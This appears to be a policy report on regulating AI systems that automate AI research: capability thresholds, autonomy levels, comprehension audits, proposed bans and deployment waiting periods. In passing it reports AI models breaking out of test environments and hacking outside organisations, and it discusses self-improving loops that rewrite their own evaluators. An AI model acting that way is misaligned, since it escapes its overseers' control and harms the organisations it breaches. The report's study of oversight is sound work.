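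OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, also use capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announces that Astra is its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This threshold concerns hacking rather than AI research, but OpenAI's response shows what a developer does when a model crosses such a threshold. It strengthened the safeguards and prepared the model for release. A developer that writes its own thresholds can also revise them just as a model approaches them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra neared the cybersecurity threshold, and that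 its new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead.

### How much the AI does alone

Many people would worry less about automated AI research if a person checked each step. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what each system improves and who checks the improvement. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that scores it, or AI research itself. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews every change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic score selects the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its improvements without human review.

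Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential case to be a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, because the system can then change what counts as an improvement. Considering both a system's autonomy and what it can change gives a better test than asking only whether a person is present. An agent that tunes a kernel overnight against a fixed correctness check works alone but can't change its goal. An agent that edits the scoring rules for the next model could do more damage, even if a person reviews its work.

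Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article whose title means "When AI starts building itself", turns the degree of autonomy into a proposed set of rules.

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restricted resources and permissions, and outside testing |
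| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous auditing |
| 5 | Carries out full RSI | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international evaluation for all experiments |

The article also proposes splitting up the loop, so that no single system both makes a change and judges it, and requiring human approval for every major change. It criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans because they start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe and don't regulate the separate parts of the loop. This is a fair criticism of a pure capability test, because a company can stop an agent from grading its own work right away, whatever the model's score.

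An autonomy test can miss extremely fast research if people are still in charge of it. Anthropic's staff still set research priorities during the period when METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists among the company's goals both an automated AI researcher and ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI could achieve both goals and do research much faster than it does today.

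Approval can also become a formality. Someone who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A company might reclassify open-ended research from level 3 to level 2 by choosing a benchmark and calling it the fixed goal.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their scheme that would matter to a regulator. The scheme takes a system's objective as given, so it doesn't assess whether the objective is still the right one. It also classifies each improvement separately. If one system improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, the scheme would put these in three categories without recording that they belong together. An inspector who approved each project on its own could miss the loop they form.

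An autonomy test can be too strict as well. A student who leaves an agent running over a weekend to train a series of tiny networks has built an unattended loop. Unless it set a minimum size, a rule against such loops would cover thousands of harmless experiments.

### Whether people understand the results

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose examining the researchers instead of the AI. They worry that people approve work they no longer understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who says staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read what the first produced. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments in which software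 developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and, on average, saved little time.

In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it. The auditor studies the code and records before telling the team, then calls a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to catch up. In the meeting, which lasts up to about ninety minutes, team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Every important aspect must have at least one team member who can explain it. The auditor also looks for evidence that the team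 members already understood the work when they approved it.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

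1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits will find at least one failure with 99% probability. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits. A small number of random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing control of its research, but is unlikely to find a single dangerous contribution. If there were one among a thousand contributions, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of picking it, so auditors would have to follow other clues.

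The audits address a danger that Anthropic acknowledges. Zinner reports that the company warns in its share-offering document that, as AI speeds up its work, it may lose sight of some processes, making them hard for anyone to understand and control. If audits had real consequences, they would also slow the company to a pace its staff could follow, without anyone having to choose that pace.

But dangerous research can pass a comprehension audit if people understand it. A small team might know exactly how it made a model better at hacking. Bodkin and colleagues also don't expect contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry knows, so a team could pass without knowing what goals its model has learned. And the audit can't tell coding from research, because people can lose track of how a billing system works just as easily. Auditors first need to test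 the purpose of the work to decide whether it falls within their remit.

A company could try to pass the audit by splitting a project into pieces so small that anyone could explain each one. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, regardless of its size. A company might also assign people to study each project solely to answer the auditors. That would be an improvement if those people understood the work and could object to it.

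### How fast the models improve

The other way to meet Anthropic's threshold depends on the combined results of all tasks rather than on individual ones. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

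Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double that rate of progress, one year would bring two normal years' gains, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic reworded the policy in April 2026 because readers could have confused the two.

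Renaming projects doesn't help a company get around this test. If a thousand small improvements to kernels, data and test environments add up to much faster progress, the total reflects that speedup, even though each improvement looked like routine engineering.

The total only becomes clear late, however, because models must finish training before anyone can score them, and it takes several models to show a trend. According to Zinner, Anthropic added to its share-offering document on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November it announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold.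 Both statements can be true, since the system card's is about a single model and the amendment's is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. If the models had, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late.

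Including expectations in the test helps with the delay, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they cannot see. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Salvaggio also points out that METR, though independent, has close ties to the industry it monitors.

Measurements can also disagree. IFP observes that Anthropic's own benchmarks pointed to a new, faster trend with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could cite the benchmarks that showed less acceleration, or attribute the acceleration to extra chips or staff. Even honest estimates of AI's contribution can differ widely, as in the dispute over whether AI accounts for 80% or 44% of Anthropic's acceleration.

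The baseline has changed too. The February version of the policy used the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, and the July version used the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. The new wording is clearer, but a limit that the company can redefine between reports is a weak constraint.

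### What crossing Anthropic's threshold triggers

Anthropic's policy sets out plans for more security and oversight now that the company has met the threshold, but it does not require the company to stop automating research. Anthropic intends to complete ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those records for threats from both people and AI systems. It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, in part by examining their internal workings. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined. It will describe its progress in regular risk reports, which at least one outside expert will review.

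Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole. It says each developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could do catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. The argument should also cover the developer's insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the models dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

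Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment only if it has a model above the threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Rivals are usually only a few months behind, so the condition will seldom apply.

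So reaching the threshold brings more scrutiny, but it does not determine which research Anthropic may automate.

### Six tasks compared

Suppose one developer uses the same agent for six jobs, and the agent's model is above whatever capability limit a rule sets. In the table, the purpose column follows Larsen and Dean's definition, the autonomy column uses Huxiu's levels, and the understanding column gives the likely outcome of a comprehension audit. The last column shows how much each job could raise the measured rate of progress.

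| Task | Purpose | Capability | Autonomy | Understanding | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix to a billing tool | Not research | Over the limit | Level 1 | Outside the audit | No effect |
| A faster chip routine for serving and training | Research, because training benefits | Over the limit | Level 2 | Fails if nobody can explain the code | Small |
| Data-filtering code | Research | Over the limit | Level 1 if a person specifies the filter | Passes if someone can explain what it removes and why | Small to moderate |
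| New reinforcement learning environments | Research | Over the limit | Level 2, or 3 if the agent decides what to teach | Fails if staff don't know what the environments reward | Possibly large |
| Pretraining experiments under human approval | Research | Over the limit | Level 3 or 4 | Passes only if the approvers follow the design and results | Possibly large |
| An unattended loop that trains a successor | Research | Over the limit | Level 5 | Fails unless someone understood the work when accepting it | Possibly very large, but visible only later |

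Only the capability test flags the billing fix, because it gives the same result for every job done with the same model. With an older model, all six jobs would pass, including the unattended loop.

The chip routine is hard to classify by purpose because it serves both customers and research. If the rule went by which team ordered the code, the developer could have the customer-service side order it and then share it with the researchers. Larsen and Dean's definition prevents this by counting any effect on capabilities, so a rule about research also covers a saving for customers.

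A data filter that removes recipes for weapons makes a model safer, and one that removes badly written text makes it more capable. The two programs could be identical apart from the description of what to remove. Under an autonomy test, either would count as ordinary help as long as a person wrote that description, even though the filter affects everything the next model learns.

Developers would probably be most tempted to relabel capabilities research as product work when building reinforcement learning environments. A developer might build one to teach its model a customer's accounting software and call it product development. But the model may learn to handle unfamiliar software in general, which would make it more capable at many other jobs. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow product work from a limit on capabilities research, so the developer would insist that the environment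 was narrow. Testing the model on unrelated tasks before and after the training could help show whether it was.

The most important disagreement is over pretraining experiments under human approval, which resemble what the OpenAI employee quoted by Scribner says the company already does. The purpose test counts them as capabilities research, and they could speed up progress a good deal. An autonomy test would allow them with a licence and an audit, and a comprehension audit would allow them if the staff understood them. The right answer depends on which danger the restriction is meant to prevent. Real human understanding helps a great deal if the worry is that a flawed model will corrupt its successor, but much less if the worry is that new abilities will arrive faster than anyone can test them, because people can understand every experiment and still run too many.

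Four of the tests would stop the unattended loop or call for the greatest caution, and its effect would eventually show in the rate of progress. But no frontier developer was known to be running such a loop in late 2026, so a rule that covered only this case would change very little at first.

A rule that exempts customers' ordinary coding has to consider the purpose of the work, because no other test separates a billing fix from pretraining experiments when the same model does both under the same supervision. Purpose is also the easiest thing to misdescribe, so the rule would need a broad definition of AI research and someone to check how projects are labeled. The degree of autonomy could then determine how much supervision each research project needs, and comprehension audits could show whether that supervision is real. Faster AI progress would be a reason to tighten all of these requirements,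 even if every project had met them.

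## Proposals to prohibit AI from improving AI

Some lawmakers and campaigners want to prohibit automated AI research instead of supervising it project by project. Some of their proposals are outcome bans, which forbid building a certain kind of AI, usually superintelligence. Others are activity bans, which forbid using AI to do AI research, whatever the result. Still others are input bans, which limit something developers need, such as very large training runs.

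An outcome ban allows a company to automate its research until it is close to building the forbidden system, so someone has to recognise that point before the company goes past it. An activity ban applies to the research directly, but regulators have to distinguish that research from other programming. An input ban is the easiest to check because inspectors can count chips, but AI agents can do a lot of research with existing models. Most of the proposals combine these approaches.

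| Proposal | Outcome | Activity | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bans superintelligence and models with traits that could lead to it | No separate ban | Pauses work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US, planned) | No separate ban | Bans recursive self-improvement until an agency approves it | Requires licences for training |
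| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Bans AI that could override human authorities | Monitors and curbs precursors | No known limit |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | Aims to prevent superintelligence | Bans research that leads towards it | Bans training above 10^24 operations and restricts large groups of chips |

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

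An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter because it covered AI that merely matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models arguably fit that description already. Under the later wording, a developer could at least argue about how many domains count as "most".

The bill would affect AI research mainly through another clause, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The clause defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes a company's internal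 use.

A company also couldn't comply by promising to use its model only for billing software, because the ban depends on what a model can do. The ban's scope would depend on how a court interpreted "automate". If it meant doing the whole research process, the ban would cover no model known in late 2026, and companies could go on automating most of their research. If doing part of the process were enough, the ban would cover every leading coding model.

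The sponsors seem to favour the broader reading. In September they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If a court drew the line somewhere in between, models might cross it within months. Chan and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's AI research that its models did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A government could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and writing weak rules.

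After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

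AI systems that were small enough and had none of the six traits would stay lawful. But on the broader reading, the department would have little frontier AI left to charter. A new general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations would very likely be able to speed up AI research, so its developer would first have to remove that ability and much of the model's programming skill with it. The Act would then stop American companies from automating research with frontier models, but ordinary programmers would lose those models too.

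Sanders's office defends the bill by pointing to the security failures of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and entered the systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. These incidents show that companies can fail to contain the models they are testing, which supports stricter containment more directly than it supports a ban on automated research. Still, a company that can't contain its current models is poorly placed to build much stronger ones quickly.

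In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in early September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Its definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, concerns power more than intelligence. The bill targets AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

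Sobel's definition avoids the problem of counting domains, but it could miss automated research. An AI system that obeyed its managers might do all of a company's research and fall outside the ban until it helped build something that did not obey. The bill would also monitor and curb precursors to superintelligence, so its effect on research would depend on what counted as a precursor. A list like the American one would cover ordinary coding tools, which a shorter list could exclude.

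The UK bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons mentions no end date for the domestic ban.

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Private members' bills such as Sobel's rarely pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Some employees of the companies it would restrict support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity.

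### Banning the research itself

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to a direct ban on AI improving AI. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill that Khanna gave CNBC in September 2026. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

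The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Placing auditors inside companies makes sense for a ban on an activity, because someone has to notice when a team describes AI research as product work.

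The bill's effect would depend mostly on what "recursively self-improve" means. If the ban covered only models that change their own weights, nearly all of today's automated research could continue, because that research is used to train successor models. If it covered any use of AI in building a successor, companies would need approval to use AI to tune a kernel or filter data. In either case, customers could probably keep their coding agents, since the ban concerns what a model does, but each new model would still need a licence.

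Casar also wants a narrower law. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI". In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), which might win some Republican votes in the new Congress. But when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Reason observes, the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A skinny bill would have to define the term, since it would contain little else.

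In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed such a prohibition at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. One of their "red lines" was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covered creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so the rule would apply even if a new system didn't count as the same AI.

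This red line would forbid AI systems from training their successors unattended. It would let a company automate most of its research as long as people took some part in the work and approved it, even if they approved hundreds of experiments a day. It also had no legal force. As of late 2026, the frontier developers could say they complied with it while their models improved faster than ever.

On 14 September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had found out how to make it safe. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, repeated the appeal two weeks later. Writing for the institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) also calls on governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States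 and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

A limit is weaker than a ban but could start sooner, because governments can pressure companies without waiting for a law. Brakel doesn't propose a level for the limit or a test for when the research has become safe, so a company could give up a few minor uses of AI and call that a limit. Customers' use of AI for coding wouldn't be affected, because the appeal covers only what companies do to improve their own models.

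### Banning large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. In November 2025, it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until someone could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

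The agreement sets two limits on the computing used in a training run:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may carry out the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs no approval.

The upper limit is low. Two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times that much computing to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and they would let the parties change it.

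The parties would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing AI chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power use and following whistleblowers' tips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking.

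A rough calculation shows why the number 16 fits the other limits. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the time 16 of them need for a run at the upper limit is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. They could reach the lower limit in a week. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would need great patience for a forbidden one.

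Limits on training size weaken as methods improve. Chan and colleagues use a rate at which the computing needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months. If that rate continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years, and its developer could then train it without breaking the upper limit. If automated research doubled the pace, the same reduction would take about 15 months.

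The draft therefore also bans algorithm research that contributes to frontier AI, and any research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on ordinary computers might fall into both groups. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible and would draw on countries' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. Inspectors would enforce it partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers.

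The research ban has to be the agreement's main safeguard against automated AI research, because the agreement lets people keep using existing models, which can propose experiments and write training code. An inspector who checked only whether chips were training or running a model would classify research agents as permitted use. The experiments could also be small enough to need no approval.

Interviews and whistleblowers work best when a secret project needs many people. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would struggle to hide forbidden work, since any of them might report it. Automation reduces the number of people who need to know. If ten people and a large group of agents could do the same research, inspectors would have only ten potential informants, perhaps chosen for their loyalty, and would need to examine the agents' logs too.

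Delay makes this problem worse. Scher and colleagues meant to stop progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. They thought their plan would work if countries adopted it at once, but warned that better AI could weaken it. A year later, the models that the plan would let people keep using were much better at AI research, so an agreement signed now would need stricter rules on what existing models may do.

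The proposal would harm ordinary software work much less than the American bill would. Programmers could keep their present coding agents but would not get better ones. Many companies and universities would have to move their chips into monitored facilities, and some machine-learning research would become illegal. Countries that refused to take part could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to.

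### What existing law requires

As of late 2026, no American or European law prohibits a company from automating its AI research. A few laws apply to some internal use of AI, mainly by requiring developers to assess and report risks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

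SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Those models seem to fall outside the law's rules on internal use, even if they do a large share of Anthropic's research. For the models it does cover, the law lets each developer decide how much automation is acceptable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't limit research automation either. The legislature first passed a tougher version, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

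The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Its voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities these providers should consider.

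The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The preamble adds that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

A developer could try to rely on these exemptions to use its best model only internally, to design the next one. A regulator might answer that designing a company's next product is essential to providing that product. The developer's case is weaker if it already sells the model, because the duties then apply to the model and its risks. The exemptions therefore protect internal use most before the model is sold, when outsiders know least about it.

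### Objections and replies

The magazine Reason objects that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish people for what a system could do, before it had harmed anyone. The bill's phrase "could lead to" has no obvious limit, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A programmer who used a powerful model might not know whether it counted as a precursor. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids, so this vagueness could also get the bill struck down if it became law.

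In remarks in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar replies that the bill follows the law on nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States banned private development of nuclear arms, negotiated with allies and adversaries, and controlled exports, without waiting for someone to set off a privately built bomb. This answers the complaint that the bill acts before any harm occurs, since waiting makes little sense if the first accident could be too severe to recover from.

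The nuclear comparison doesn't resolve the complaint about vagueness. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, and few businesses need weapons-grade uranium. They have no equally clear measure of a model's capacity to automate research, and millions of programmers use models that may have that capacity. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count. The comparison is therefore a better argument for MIRI's limits than for the precursor clause in Casar's own bill.

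Companies would also look for ways around a ban. They could keep each training run just below 10^25 operations and rely on better methods, or have a person sign off on each experiment so that the AI no longer counted as improving itself. They could also move their research to a country without a ban. Even with a strict law, officials would depend on a company's records to find out what its agents had done.

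The proposals address some of the ways a ban could be evaded. The MIRI draft combines chip tracking with limits on research so that evading one control doesn't defeat the whole agreement, and it lets the parties lower the thresholds as methods improve. It also aims for worldwide membership. The Sanders and Casar bill would use export controls and seek agreements with other countries, and Khanna's auditors would see work that never leaves the company. These measures wouldn't catch everything, but a ban could still slow research a good deal if it stopped the largest developers, because they have most of the chips that experiments need.

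The last main objection is that a ban would sacrifice too much. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed ban would mean forgoing useful AI, expose some commercial secrets, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. It would also create some openings for authoritarian governments. They reply that many experts see about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that other industries accept strict rules to prevent risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

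If the 10% figure is roughly right and a ban would remove most of the danger, even very large economic losses could be worth accepting. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely, or who expects secret projects to continue despite a ban, could reasonably oppose one. The 10% figure covers future AI in general, so it doesn't measure how much banning automated research alone would reduce the danger.

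The losses would differ greatly between proposals. Under MIRI's agreement, hospitals and software companies could keep the AI they had. On the broader reading of the American bill, they would lose the strongest models already in use, as would researchers who use those models to study AI safety.

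## Waiting periods and blocks on using new models for AI research

A less drastic way to slow automated AI research is to make companies do it with older models. Under a waiting period, or deployment lag, a company may train a new model but must wait a set time before using it for capabilities research.

A waiting period begins when a company trains a model that is significantly more capable than the ones its researchers already use. During this period, staff and agents continue working with the older models while testers look for faults in the new one. When the period ends, they start using the new model for research too, which speeds up their work. Once the company has built a still better model with its help, another waiting period begins.

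### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei asked in November 2026 for a federal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could later lengthen substantially. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Operators lower control rods into a nuclear reactor to slow its chain reaction.

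Amodei was looking for a principled line between mundane uses of AI, such as writing data filters, and full RSI. A waiting period would draw that line by the model's age. A company could use an old model for any research task, with any degree of autonomy, but could not use a new one for capabilities research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from other work, but only for the newest models.

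A waiting period alone wouldn't prevent full RSI, although Amodei presents the rule as a way to do so. After the 90 days, a company could let its new model build a successor with nobody supervising. The rule would put at least three months between such steps, which would give testers and officials time to object, but somebody would need the power to act on their objections.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Reuters sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign that AI companies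 find it hard to balance safety against investors' demands and rivals' progress (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### How much time a wait buys

Suppose a company needs 120 days of research with its newest model to produce the next one. If research stopped completely during a waiting period, a 14-day wait would add about 12% to that time, a 60-day wait 50% and a 90-day wait 75%.

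The real delay is smaller because research continues with the older model. The company loses only the difference between the two models. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Wait | Delay if research stopped | Delay if the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
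|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days (12%) | about 3 days (2%) | 7 days (6%) |
| 60 days | 60 days (50%) | 12 days (10%) | 30 days (25%) |
| 90 days | 90 days (75%) | 18 days (15%) | 45 days (38%) |

If each new generation of models made research 1.25 times as fast, three generations a year would roughly double its speed in a year. Even at that pace, a 60-day wait before using each new model for research would delay the company's research by only 12 days per generation.

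These losses add up because each late model delays the next. A fixed wait also has a larger effect as the loop speeds up. A 60-day wait could lengthen a 120-day generation by up to half, but if automation cut the generation to 30 days, the same wait could make it up to three times as long.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the total effect of waiting periods. Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If a company kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

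All these figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. For the longer wait, the forecasters also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Congress is very unlikely to pass a law that soon, and Amodei's rule would cover only significant improvements, so the real delay would probably be shorter than the estimate.

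A law that took effect in 2028 might come too late to delay the full automation of AI research. All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predict that it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define full automation as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

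Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't provide that much time.

In their results, a 14-day wait produced about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, but a 60-day wait produced only 2.1. The lower ratio suggests that a full year's delay would require a wait of almost six months, or longer if the ratio keeps falling.

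Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't show that the model is right. A variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much the model's results depend on its assumptions. The variant separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, where feedback is fairly clear. The second is knowing whether a measured gain reflects anything of real value, which is harder to learn from a score. If AI improves much more slowly at the second than at the first, the projected date for automating nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month change is at least four times the delay that Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days.

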